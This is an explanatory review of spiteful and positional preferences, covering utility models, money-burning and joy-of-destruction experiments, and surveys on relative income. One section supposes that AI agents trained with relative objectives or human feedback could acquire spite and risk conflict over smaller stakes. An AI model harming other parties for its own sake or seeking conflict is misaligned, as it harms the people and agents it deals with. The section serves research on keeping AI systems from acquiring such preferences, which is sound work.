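# Spiteful and positional preferences in people, trained agents and human feedback data

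## What spite and positional preference mean

Economists say people have social preferences when they care about other people's material payoffs as well as their own. Most research on them concerns friendly preferences, such as generosity and fairness. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of experiments, Fehr and Charness (2024) use the term both for people who give up money to help others and for people who give it up to hurt them.

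Spite is a preference for another's loss for its own sake, strong enough that a person would give something up to cause it. A positional preference is a preference about how one's payoff compares with other people's. Among people with positional preferences, rank-seekers want to come out ahead and don't mind by how much, while gap-seekers want the difference between their payoff and other people's to be as favourable as possible. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied these preferences in laboratories, using small sums of money. Some AI researchers now ask whether trained systems could acquire them too.

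Several related motives can lead to the same acts. Envy is discomfort at being behind, and it can lead a person to work harder or to make the other person worse off. Inequality aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs whether you are behind or ahead, though it is usually stronger when you are behind. Negative reciprocity is harming someone because they harmed you or because you expect them to. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* describes it as enjoying a cut in the payoff of a "foe", someone you think has harmed you or wants to.

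### Harm as an end and harm as a means

All of these are claims about what a person values, and behaviour is a poor guide to that. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, separate spite from punishment by motive. A punisher harms someone in order to change how that person behaves later, so the harm is a means. For a spiteful person the harm is the end, and any later benefit is secondary. (Biologists also use "spite" for harming non-relatives in a way that benefits one's own relatives, which is a different idea.)

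Watson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys removed access when the partner had more food, regardless of how the partner got it, and Watson and colleagues count this as spite. But envy or inequality aversion would explain the capuchins' behavior equally well, since the partner was better off. Stronger evidence of spite would be a monkey removing access from a partner that had less.

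Motives are also hard to identify in human experiments. Raihani and Bshary (2019) argue in *Punishment* that people who pay to harm others may be deterring cheats, taking revenge, evening out payoffs or trying to get ahead. In most laboratory games the punisher pays less than the target loses, so punishment improves the punisher's relative position whatever its purpose.

Authors define spite differently. Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade (2008), in *Spite and Development*, define it as wanting to reduce another's payoff merely to raise one's own relative payoff, which is gap-seeking. Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011), in *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, define it as pleasure in lowering someone else's well-being, even at a cost to oneself, and exclude negative reciprocity. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, count vengefulness as spite,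 provided the agent values revenge for its own sake. The narrower sense, which excludes revenge, is more useful for interpreting experiments, because vengeful and spiteful people behave differently towards someone who has done them no harm.

### The formulas

Let x be the chooser's payoff and y the other person's. U is utility, the number the chooser tries to maximize. For a selfish chooser, U = x.

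The simplest formula for spite is linear:

U = x − s·y

The positive number s measures the strength of the spite. Someone with s = 0.3 would pay up to 30 cents to make the other person lose a dollar.

A gap-seeker adds a bonus for the difference between the two payoffs:

U = x + g(x − y)

The weight g is the value the chooser places on each dollar of lead, in addition to the money itself. The size of the lead doesn't matter to a rank-seeker. One simple formula for a rank-seeker's utility is U = x + r·k, where k is 1 when the chooser is ahead, 0 in a tie and −1 when behind, and r is the value of moving up one step.

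For inequality aversion the standard formula dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which the chooser is behind, or zero if not behind, and max(x − y, 0) is the amount by which the chooser is ahead, or zero if not ahead. So α is how much the chooser dislikes each dollar of being behind, and β is how much they dislike each dollar of being ahead. With more than two people, the chooser compares their payoff with each of the others' and averages the results.

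Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At β = 1, the person would throw a dollar away to shrink the lead, and Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A person who is behind will give up one dollar to remove more than (1 + α)/α dollars from the other person, so someone with α = 4 would give up a dollar to remove any amount above $1.25.

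A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but rule out negative values because these people would have virtually no effect on the outcome of the games they analyse. This modelling convenience excludes gap-seekers from the best-known model in the field, because the formula becomes x + α(x − y) only when β equals −α.

Negative reciprocity also depends on a belief about the other person. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* models two players who simultaneously decide whether to destroy some of each other's money. Destroying gives a player satisfaction S + R·p and costs c, where S is spite, R is the wish to retaliate, and p is the probability the player assigns to being attacked. A player with S above c attacks even when sure that the partner is peaceful. If S is zero, the player attacks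 only when R·p exceeds c, so the same person can attack a partner they fear but not one they trust.

### One example with three choices

Experimenters call it money burning when a participant destroys part of another's earnings with no material gain to themselves. Suppose a chooser can pay 1 to burn 4 of another person's money, and gets this offer once when the two are tied, once when behind and once when ahead. The other person makes no decisions. Payoffs are written (self, other). The table gives the change in the chooser's utility from burning, and a positive number means the chooser burns.

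| Position | Payoffs before and after | Selfish | Spiteful | Gap-seeking | Rank-seeking | Inequality-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | (8,8) → (7,4) | −1 | 4s − 1 | 3g − 1 | r − 1 | −1 − 3β |
| Behind | (5,10) → (4,6) | −1 | 4s − 1 | 3g − 1 | −1 | 3α − 1 |
| Ahead | (10,5) → (9,1) | −1 | 4s − 1 | 3g − 1 | −1 | −1 − 3β |

A selfish chooser never burns, while a spiteful one with s above 1/4 burns in all three positions because harm costs the same in each. An inequality-averse chooser burns only when behind, and only if α is above 1/3, because burning when tied or ahead makes the payoffs less equal. A rank-seeker with r above 1 burns only when tied, where paying 1 moves it into first place.

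The rank-seeker's pattern depends on the specific payoffs. Burning improves the chooser's relative position by 3, which is too little to close a deficit of 5. From (5,7), the same offer would lead to (4,3), and a rank-seeker would take it if it valued moving up two steps in rank at more than the 1 it would lose.

These choices also fail to distinguish some motives. An envious chooser who dislikes being behind but is neutral about being ahead (α positive, β zero) acts just like an inequality-averse one. Separating the two requires a choice in which the chooser is ahead and can help the other person, such as moving from (10,5) to (9,9). The inequality-averse chooser accepts if β is above 1/5, and the envious one refuses. Negative reciprocity is a bigger problem, because someone who expected the other person to attack might burn in all three positions and appear spiteful. The other person therefore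 has to be passive.

Abbink and colleagues ran a nearly identical design with students in Rennes. Choosers could give up 10 points to remove 50 from a victim. Some pairs started tied at 50 points each. In others the chooser started behind, by as much as 50 to 600, or ahead, by as much as 600 to 50. The victims could not affect the choosers. Choosers gave up slightly fewer points per point removed than in the table, so an inequality-averse chooser who was behind would remove the victim's points once α passed 1/4.

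### Why these choices cannot separate spite from gap-seeking

In the table the spiteful and the gap-seeking chooser behave alike, and this is no accident of the numbers. The gap-seeker's formula rearranges as follows:

x + g(x − y) = (1 + g)·x − g·y = (1 + g)·[x − (g/(1 + g))·y]

Multiplying a utility by a positive number doesn't change any choice, so we can drop the factor 1 + g in front. This leaves linear spite with s = g/(1 + g). Every gap-seeker therefore makes the same choice as a spiteful agent with this s from any menu of two-person allocations. The thresholds in the table are an example, since g = 1/3 corresponds to s = 1/4.

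In the other direction the formula is g = s/(1 − s), which works only while s is below 1. Someone with s above 1 would pay a dollar to destroy a dollar of someone else's money, or even slightly less than a dollar. A gap-seeker never would, because doing so doesn't widen the gap. Only this kind of choice could rule out gap-seeking, and only a very spiteful person would make it.

Fehr and colleagues discuss an experiment that comes close to this test. Participants could contribute to a common pot and then pay to punish one another, and some who had contributed nothing punished those who had. They did so when each dollar they spent took more than a dollar from the target, but not when it took only a dollar. Fehr and colleagues rightly describe the result as consistent with a wish to widen the payoff gap. But linear spite with s below 1 predicts the same result, so the experiment is evidence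 against extreme spite, not against milder spite.

Many researchers merge spite and positional preference. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, acknowledge that wanting to harm someone and wanting to beat them are distinct motives, but label both "spiteful" because they predict the same choices in their experiment. Fehr and Charness classify people by the weight they put on another person's payoff when behind and when ahead. In each case, the weight on their own payoff is 1 minus that weight. People with two negative weights are "envious/spiteful". If both weights equal −w, the formula becomes x + w(x − y), where x is the person's own payoff and y is the other's, so their standard spiteful type is algebraically someone who wants to increase their lead over the other person.

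Evidence other than the choices themselves can help a little to distinguish gap-seeking from spite proper. When Fehr and colleagues asked villagers in northern India why they had punished a player who had behaved cooperatively, one answered "To reduce B compared to me" and another "Imposing a loss in the game gives enjoyment". The first answer sounds like gap-seeking and the second like spite, though people's explanations after the fact are weak evidence.

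### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing. The two play once and anonymously, so a selfish responder should take any positive offer, but responders often reject low ones.

Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game is offered a share q of a sum of 1. An inequality-averse responder, who puts weight α on being behind, values accepting a share below half at q − α(1 − 2q) and rejecting at zero, and so rejects anything below α/(1 + 2α). For α = 1/3, that threshold is one fifth of the money. A spiteful responder, who puts negative weight s on the proposer's payoff, compares q − s(1 − q) with zero and rejects anything below s/(1 + s), which is also one fifth for s = 1/4. Turning down one fifth means giving up 1 part to destroy 4, the same ratio as in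 the three choices, and both responders are behind at every offer they would reject. A reciprocal responder may reject the same offer because it seems hostile. Rejections alone are therefore weak evidence of which motive is at work. Only a responder who refused an equal split would clearly be spiteful, and under the linear formula that requires an s above 1.

### The social value orientation angle

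Psychologists often summarise how a person weighs their own payoff against another's as an angle, the social value orientation. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced the slider version. The person makes six choices, each time picking a point on a line between two allocations, such as (85,15) and (100,50). The score is

angle = arctan[(mean payoff to other − 50) / (mean payoff to self − 50)]

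A larger angle means more concern for the other person. Someone who always maximises their own payoff scores between −7.82 and 7.82 degrees. The score can vary because one of the six lines gives the chooser 85 at every point, so a selfish person has no reason to prefer one point on it to another. Someone who always maximises the gap between their own payoff and the other person's scores −16.26 degrees. Murphy and colleagues call people "competitive" if they score below −12.04 degrees, which is halfway between −7.82 and −16.26. They call people "individualistic" between −12.04 and 22.45 degrees, "prosocial" between 22.45 and 57.15, and "altruistic" above 57.15.

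The cut-off is strict enough to miss some spiteful people. Only the line from (85,15) to (100,50) lets a person harm the other at their own expense, by giving up 15 to remove 35. A linearly spiteful chooser does this only if s is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With s = 0.3, the same person would burn in all three positions of the earlier example but score −7.82, which counts as individualistic. A low angle is therefore decent evidence of competitive or spiteful preferences, but an angle near zero does not rule them out.

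At the other end of the scale, the angle doesn't identify inequality aversion. A person who always picks the most equal split scores 37.48 degrees and counts as prosocial, even if they would burn money when behind. Fehr and Charness leave these measures out of their review of people's preferences for this reason. Murphy and colleagues provide nine further items to separate people who want equality from people who want the largest total, but the angle doesn't use them. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the six items to eight language models and found that the angle shifted with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

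### Why the question arises for AI

The main worry about spite is conflict. Macé and colleagues argue that a spiteful agent minds a fight less than a selfish one does, because it values the other side's losses. Suppose a conflict would destroy 10 units on each side. A selfish agent counts this as a loss of 10, while an agent with s = 0.5 counts it as a loss of 5 and so will risk a fight over smaller stakes. Winning is also worth more to the spiteful agent, since the loser ends up with less. Macé and colleagues add that spite need not make conflict more destructive on balance. Their argument is conceptual and they report no experiments. They focus on preferences rather than other features of an agent's behaviour because agents will generally work to preserve what they value.

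The question matters in practice for two common ways of training AI systems. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. The designers may choose a relative objective, which rewards an agent for doing better than others, as in any game with a winner. Another agent's loss then counts as a gain. An agent that harms its rivals under such an objective is doing what the training rewarded, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it would still harm them if it had nothing to gain or lose.

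In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs from a language model and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict people's choices and score new outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Macé and colleagues suggest that this process could also introduce spite, if the people giving feedback favour retaliation that benefits nobody and the language model learns that preference.

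## Experiments in which people pay to destroy others' money

Economists have run money-burning experiments since the late 1990s, and usually some participants destroy others' money. Their motives are harder to identify, because in most of these experiments both players can burn money at the same time, and some may do so only because they expect the other player to burn theirs.

### Unfair gifts and the price of burning

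*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2000) reports the experiment that started this literature, run mostly at Warwick University in 1998. Each session had four players, who sat behind screens and never learned who had done what. In each of ten betting rounds they received "doblons", worth 0.6 pence each, and could stake any of them on a one-in-three chance of winning twice the stake. Zizzo and Oswald deliberately favoured the two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet, giving them 130 doblons a round instead of 100 and later a gift of 500 more, and all the players knew this. By the end the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

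Each player could then pay to burn any amount of the other players' money. The price varied between sessions, from 2 to 25 doblons for every 100 burned. Burning earned nobody anything, and there was only one round of it. Even so, 62.5% of the players burned others' money (Zizzo and Oswald round this up to two thirds), and the average player lost almost half of their earnings.

Confusion explains little of the burning. In about half of the sessions, the experimenters also explained the rules aloud, stressing that nobody could gain by eliminating other people's money. Among players who seemed to understand the game, 58% of those who heard the explanation burned, against 67% of those who didn't. A bigger concern is that Zizzo and Oswald reset negative final balances to zero, so a player who expected to lose everything could burn for free. Burners and non-burners went bankrupt at about the same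 rate, just over a quarter, but that is only an indirect check on what players expected.

The price of burning mattered surprisingly little. Players burned about 940 doblons on average at the three lower prices and 525 at the highest, but the share who burned anything was unrelated to price. If the burners were spiteful in the linear sense, a player would burn whenever s was above the price. Anyone with s between 0.02 and 0.25 would then burn in the cheapest sessions but not in the most expensive ones, so the share of burners would fall as the price rose. Inequality aversion also predicts a fall, and Zizzo and Oswald admit that no existing model explains the result. But with only 29 sessions at Warwick spread over four prices, they could easily have missed a moderate fall.

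Players mostly burned the money of richer opponents. About 71% of the richer burners and 81% of the poorer ones burned at least as much from the wealthiest of their three opponents as from the second wealthiest, and at least as much from the second as from the third. The rank correlation between an opponent's wealth and how heavily a player burned them was 0.58, compared with 0.16 for simulated players who burned at random, so the pattern isn't explained just by rich players having more to lose. Linear spite doesn't explain it either, because a doblon costs the same to destroy whoever owns it, which gives a purely spiteful player no reason to single out the rich.

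How the victims got their money also mattered. Players without gifts destroyed roughly one extra doblon for each doblon the victim had received as a gift, and cared much less about money won by betting. Favoured players did the opposite, and about 15% of the burners among them burned the disadvantaged players at least as heavily as they burned other favoured players. One favoured player explained afterwards, "So I fried them first", and Zizzo and Oswald suspect that favoured players expected an attack and retaliated in advance.

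Zizzo later ran a version in which people could burn others' money without any risk of having their own burned. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of the field, reports that participants burned less in that version and responded more to the price, but their burning still reduced inequality. Some of the burning at Warwick therefore probably happened because people expected others to burn their money.

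### The joy-of-destruction game

Zizzo and Oswald's players had an obvious grievance, which the joy-of-destruction game removes by giving both players the same endowment, at least on average. In the original version, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, paid 40 students at Tilburg University to rate magazine advertisements. After each round, the students could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. They kept the same anonymous partner for eight or ten rounds.

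In the open treatment, students could see how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden treatment, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, from nothing to €1.60, so students usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner had caused. Students destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions in the open treatment and 39.4% in the hidden one. In the open treatment, destruction declined after the early rounds, and victims retaliated quickly when it did occur. In both treatments, destruction rose sharply in the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

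Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, and they have some evidence against other explanations. Students who earned little in a round didn't destroy significantly more, which counts against inequality aversion. In the hidden treatment, the amount a student destroyed was unrelated to the loss they had just suffered, which counts against revenge. But Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge that students may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same. Destruction was also free, so a purely selfish student had no reason to avoid it. The experiment involved only 20 pairs.

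Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, dealt with two of these problems by having people play only once and charging them a fifth of whatever they destroyed. Jeon and Mago report that 10% of its participants destroyed money in the open treatment and 25.8% in the hidden one. Nobody can retaliate after a single round, so fear of retaliation can't explain the gap. The natural explanation is that people feel less guilt or shame about harm that could have happened anyway.

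Hiding the burning could also increase it by changing expectations. If people think others will burn more when it is hidden, those who want to retaliate will burn more too. Among the burners, 85.7% in the open treatment and 56.3% in the hidden one expected their partner to burn. So only about 1.4% of all participants in the open treatment burned without expecting their partner to, compared with about 11% in the hidden treatment. The behaviour of these people looks most like spite. The open-treatment figures may rest on very few burners, since 85.7% equals six out of seven.

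Jeon and Mago describe a similar pattern among pastoralists in southern Namibia, where Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann ran a version of the game in which burning money costs the player. In areas with poor grazing, 40% of players burned their partner's money, compared with 23% in better areas. Among players who didn't expect their partner to burn, 22% burned in the poor areas and 7% in the better ones. Prediger and colleagues think long exposure to scarcity and competition makes people more hostile.

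### What raises and lowers destruction

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries, in which people could reduce someone else's income with no prospect of financial gain. On average, participants did so at about 30% of opportunities and destroyed about 20% of the maximum they could. The rate differed widely between games. It was 60% in vendetta games, where two players take turns paying to steal from each other, and 14% in social dilemmas with several rounds of punishment.

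Karakostas and colleagues define antisocial behaviour by its effect on the victim, so their 30% figure includes retaliation, envy and anger at unfair treatment, and is not an estimate of how common spite is. Their work is more useful for showing what makes people destroy more or less, which they also examined in a separate analysis of 51 money-burning and joy-of-destruction studies with around 16,784 participants.

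Fairness and visibility both seem to restrain people. In those 51 studies, people destroyed money about 9 percentage points less often when everyone had received or earned it under the same rules. In the full data set, they did so about 15 points less often when other participants could see what they did, although this estimate is imprecise. Being seen only by the victim made no clear difference.

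People destroyed more when they played once rather than repeatedly, and when an authority pressured them to destroy. In the 51 studies, they also destroyed more of an outsider's money than when the experimenters did nothing to create groups. Arbitrary labels may not be enough to cause this, since Jeon and Mago report extra destruction against political opponents and other ethnic groups, but no extra destruction in an experiment that assigned people to groups arbitrarily. Charging people to destroy money reduced how often they did it in the 51 studies, but not how much they destroyed.

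Unequal payoffs had no such effect. The pooled data don't show that people who are behind through bad luck destroy more often, even though Zizzo and Oswald's players targeted the rich. Karakostas and colleagues suggest that differences between studies could be hiding the effect, or that disadvantaged players may expect restraint from advantaged ones and show it in return.

They found that people destroy more in online and field experiments than in laboratories. People also destroy more under the strategy method, in which participants say in advance what they would do in each possible situation. If anything, published studies report less destruction than unpublished ones.

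### Sorting people by motive

Staněk and colleagues tried to count how many people destroy others' money out of spite, and found very few. They gave 300 students three tasks, and in each one a student could destroy 30 Czech crowns of a partner's money for free.

In the standard game, both players had 60 crowns, about €2.30, and decided simultaneously whether to burn. In the conditional task, each student faced a new partner and chose whether to burn if that partner had burned in the standard game, and whether to burn if the partner had not. In the passive task, the student had 30 crowns and the partner, who made no decision, had 60.

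The conditional and passive tasks are enough to sort people into types:

| Type | Burns if partner burned | Burns if partner did not | Burns a richer, passive partner's money | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | No | No | No | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Yes | No | No | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Yes | No | Yes | 6% |
| Spiteful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7% |

The remaining 2% chose inconsistently. Reciprocal and inequality-averse students both burn in response to burning, the former to retaliate and the latter to close the gap that the partner's burning opened. The passive partner distinguishes the two types because there is still a gap but nothing to retaliate for, so only the inequality-averse student has a reason to burn.

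In the standard game, 26 students (8.6%) burned their partner's money. Five of them were spiteful and 15 were reciprocal. The other 120 or so reciprocal students burned nothing. Expectations help to explain this. Among students who matched their partner's behaviour in the conditional task, each extra percentage point in the expected chance of an attack raised the chance of burning by about half a percentage point.

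Staněk and colleagues also ran open and hidden versions of the standard game and found no significant difference between them. Their sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting a difference as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. The result casts doubt, at least for Czech and Slovak students, on the idea that many people are spiteful but act on it only when they can hide it.

Because burning was free, even very weak spite should have shown up, so 1.7% is strikingly low. But a selfish student would be indifferent about burning and could fall in any row of the table. Staněk and colleagues expected selfish students to choose inconsistently, and take the low rate of inconsistency as a sign that there were few of them. However, a selfish student who never burned would count as nice, and one who copied the partner would count as reciprocal. The conditional task also uses the strategy method, so the 45%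 who said they would retaliate may be an overestimate.

The spiteful row contains five people, so sampling error alone would allow a true share from about 0.5% to 4%. The row would also include any rank-seekers and gap-seekers, because burning turns a tie into a lead when the partner hasn't burned, and a deficit into a tie in the other cases. Researchers who gave a trained agent the same tasks would face the same ambiguity.

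### When the victim cannot strike back

Some experiments find that burning largely stops when the victim has no way to burn, as it should if most burning is reciprocal. Jeon and Mago describe a first-strike game by Abbink and de Haan, in which two players build up earnings over many rounds and either can pay to "deactivate" the other. Deactivation wipes out the victim's earnings so far, reduces what they can earn later and leaves them unable to retaliate. When only one player had this power, nobody used it. When both had it, the destruction rate was 77.8%, and most of the strikes came in the first round.

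Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi found a similar result in a single-round version. About half of their participants paid to destroy the other person's money when both sides could do so, compared with 4% when only they could. Most of those who had done so chose to defend themselves instead when given that option.

First-strike experiments are good evidence that fear makes people attack, but weaker evidence about reciprocity. Attacking protects the player in a first-strike game, so a frightened player can attack without any wish to retaliate. Attacking gives no protection in a joy-of-destruction game, because it can't change the partner's decision. Someone who destroys money there because they expect an attack must want to retaliate in some way. An experiment by Jauernig and Uhl, described by Staněk and colleagues, is a better test of that motive. Players could commit in advance not to destroy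 money, and others harmed the committed players less often than the uncommitted ones.

Other one-sided experiments still find some burning. Jeon and Mago report a burning rate of 15.5% in a study by Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse. In their own online experiment with Chowdhury, about 11% of American participants reduced the income of a stranger they knew nothing about when it was free to do so. Lower stakes may partly explain the difference from the first-strike games, since taking a little money from a stranger is much milder than wiping out everything they have earned.

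The highest rate of burning comes from the Rennes experiment of Abbink and colleagues, where choosers paid 10 points to destroy 50 of a passive victim's points in 25.2% of cases. Choosers burned points less often when they were behind than when they were tied or ahead. At the largest leads, at least a third of them burned points. Of the choosers who faced both kinds of inequality, 26 burned more when ahead and 12 burned more when behind. Reciprocity can't explain this because the victims were passive, and inequality aversion predicts burning only by choosers who are behind. The remaining explanations are spite or some positional preference, and this result is the best evidence for them in any of these experiments.

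But the pattern depended on the wording. Abbink and colleagues gave other students the same pairs of outcomes, presented as a chance to give the other person 50 points and gain 10 themselves. These students turned the offer down in 24% of cases, about as often overall as the first group had chosen to destroy, but now they did so more when they were behind. People with a fixed preference over payoffs would make the same choice under both descriptions. Abbink and colleagues think the option to destroy puts people in a competitive frame of mind.

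Some people may also destroy money because the experiment gives them nothing else to do. Jeon and Mago cite work by Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer in which adding another activity alongside the game significantly reduced destruction. Boredom is a less convincing explanation of the Rennes results, because the overall rate of destruction hardly changed when the wording swapped which option counted as taking action.

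### Burning under the cover of a group

In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) had 795 Slovak university students play a costly joy-of-destruction game, either alone or in groups of three. In the anonymous group condition, each member decided privately, and the experimenters randomly picked one member's decision to count for the whole group. No one ever learned whose decision it was. Among students playing alone, 4% chose to destroy, compared with 13% in the anonymous group condition.

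In a group, a member's choice costs money and does harm only if it is picked, which reduces the expected cost and harm by the same proportion. Someone with a fixed level of linear spite should therefore choose as they would alone. Bauer and colleagues conclude that some people have a latent wish to be nasty, which they normally suppress to protect their self-image, and that sharing responsibility makes it easier to act on that wish.

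Accountability removed most of the effect. When group members knew that the others would see their choices, 7% destroyed others' money. When the three members had to talk and reach a joint decision, the rate was 2%.

Expected retaliation could have contributed to these results, because the students' counterparts could also burn money. Bauer and colleagues addressed this in a later experiment with 3,349 adults, in which the counterpart was passive and participants could help as well as harm. People were again more likely to destroy money under group cover. The same was true in a nationally representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults playing the standard game, and Bauer and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern among adolescents in Slovakia and Uganda.

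This is hard to reconcile with Staněk and colleagues' finding that cover makes no difference. The type of cover may matter. In their hidden treatment, chance might have caused the victim's loss, but the student still made the decision alone, whereas group members can tell themselves that someone else probably decided. However, this doesn't explain why Abbink and Herrmann found a large effect when chance was the only cover.

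### Antisocial punishment

In public-goods games, people pay into a common pot and can often punish each other afterwards. Contributors typically punish free-riders, but Abbink and colleagues note that many selfish players punish contributors. The studies they cite include *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), which defines punishment as antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

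Antisocial punishment looks like spite, since the target has done nothing to deserve it, but the motive is often unclear. A player who punishes an average contributor may hope to raise that person's contribution. A free-rider may be retaliating against people who punished free-riders earlier, or who seem likely to. Jeon and Mago add that some researchers see antisocial punishment as a way to gain status. Karakostas and colleagues found these motives so hard to separate that they left out games with a single stage of punishment. They included games in which players can punish back, but retaliation generally drives punishment in the later rounds.

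It is also unclear how much societies differ in destructiveness more broadly. In the full data set of Karakostas and colleagues, people destroyed less in the Americas and Asia-Pacific than in Europe, with no difference between Africa and Europe. These regional differences were weaker in money-burning and joy-of-destruction games alone. Only four of the 95 studies took place in Africa, and local conditions can matter as much as the region, as in Namibia.

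### Burning the earnings of language-model users

A recent experiment shows how strongly victims' conduct affects whether others destroy their money. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, first paid people in Britain to count emojis in five picture grids. Some of them could click a button to see the correct answer from a language model, Google's Gemini. Then 491 other British adults each received 40 tokens, which they could spend to cut the first group's bonuses. Each token spent removed five from a bonus of 100. The targets couldn't retaliate, and all of them had counted every grid correctly.

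Participants destroyed about 10% of the target's bonus, on average, when the target had no access to the model, and the same amount when they could see that the target had access but hadn't used it. The share destroyed rose steadily with use, reaching 36% for targets who had used the model on all five grids. Among targets who reported their own use, those who said they had never used the model lost 11.5%. This was slightly more than when non-use was visible, perhaps because participants didn't believe the reports.

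Spite alone can't explain the rise from 10% to 36%. The price of burning and the target's bonus were the same in every case, so a spiteful or envious participant had no reason to treat the targets differently. The targets differed in how they got the money, as with the gifts in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment. Niszczota and Grützner think that participants were punishing people for taking a shortcut, and participants tended to burn more from users they rated as lazy. Participants who regularly used language models themselves increased their burning less steeply.

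Participants burned an average of 10% even when the target had done all the work, though at least half of them burned nothing from these targets. Spite could explain some of this burning, but so could envy, because the target's bonus was larger than the participant's 40 tokens. With fixed fees included, however, the participant earned more than the target.

Each participant made 13 such decisions using the strategy method, which may have encouraged them to burn more money as use increased. Niszczota and Grützner found similar results when they looked only at the first block of decisions, but a block could still contain six levels of use.

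### How common is spite?

Estimates of how common spite is depend heavily on how one counts it. In Rennes, 61% of the choosers who faced all 14 destruction choices burned money at least once. Averaged over decisions, the burning rate was 25%. Staněk and colleagues count people as spiteful only if they burn at every opportunity, which nobody in Rennes did.

Burning 50 points cost 10 in Rennes, which requires s above 0.2, while burning was free in Staněk and colleagues' experiment, so any positive s was enough. If s were fixed across experiments, more people should have burned a harmless partner's money when it was free, but far fewer did. The samples differ, but both consisted mainly of students, and it seems more likely that the situation brings out or suppresses spite than that students in Rennes are many times more spiteful.

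Standard designs probably also inflate destruction rates, because people can only harm the other person or do nothing. Bauer and colleagues found less total destruction in the experiment that offered a kind option and had a passive counterpart than in the standard game, although the samples were comparable. They recommend caution about the often high rates in standard games. A reasonable guess is that a few per cent of people will pay to harm a stranger who is no threat and has no unfair advantage, and that perhaps 10% to 25% will do so when the setting encourages it.

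Even these people may be gap-seekers, because in almost all of the costly experiments the destroyer removes more money than they pay. Jeon and Mago know of one exception, a study by Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer in which destroying money costs the destroyer as much as it costs each other group member. Destruction in that study fell to almost nothing when the experimenters stressed that the money was common property. This would fit a population of gap-seekers, who would gain no lead by destroying money, but the emphasis on common property could also explain it.

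## Surveys and field data on relative income and rank

Money-burning experiments involve small sums and strangers. Economists have also used surveys, happiness data and pay records to study how people feel about their position in ordinary life. Many people care how their income compares with others', but hardly any of these studies give people a chance to harm someone else.

### Choosing between two worlds

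The standard survey question comes from *Is More Always Better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998). Students and staff at Harvard's school of public health chose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half of their income to earn more than others.

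Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between two worlds, and let them say that they had no preference. In world A, the respondent has €3,000 a month after tax and others have €2,000. In world B, the respondent has €4,000 and others have €6,000. Of the respondents, 32.8% chose A. Most earlier surveys used small classroom groups or convenience samples, so the German figure is probably the better guide to the general population.

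Taken literally, people who choose A give up €1,000 to take €4,000 from the average other person. The ratio is the same as in the earlier three-choice example, so a linearly spiteful person would choose A if s were above 1/4, and a gap-seeker would if g were above 1/3. But a rank-seeker would also choose A if moving from behind to ahead were worth more than €1,000 to them. An inequality-averse person would too if α were above (1 + β)/2, because the gap in B is twice as large as the gap in A. The income question alone can't separate these motives.

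Behringer and colleagues also asked people whether they would rather owe €400,000 while others owed €600,000, or owe €300,000 while others owed €200,000. People who choose the larger debt again give up €1 for every €4 that others lose, so anyone with a fixed level of linear spite or gap-seeking should answer this question the same way as the income question. Yet only 16.4% chose the larger debt. At least half of the people who chose to be ahead in income must therefore have had some other reason, or must care about position in income but not in debt.

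Position seems to matter most for personal qualities and least for leisure and safety. A child's IQ was the only item in the German survey for which more people wanted their child to be ahead (at 100 while others were at 90) than to have a higher score (110 while others were at 120). A quarter preferred working 38 hours a week while others worked 41 over working 35 while others worked 32. Solnick and Hemenway also found that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and that vacation time was the least positional. The Overcoming Bias post *Mea Culpa* quotes their 2005 survey, in which people cared more about position in goods than in bads such as unpleasant dental procedures. Health and safety were among the least positional items.

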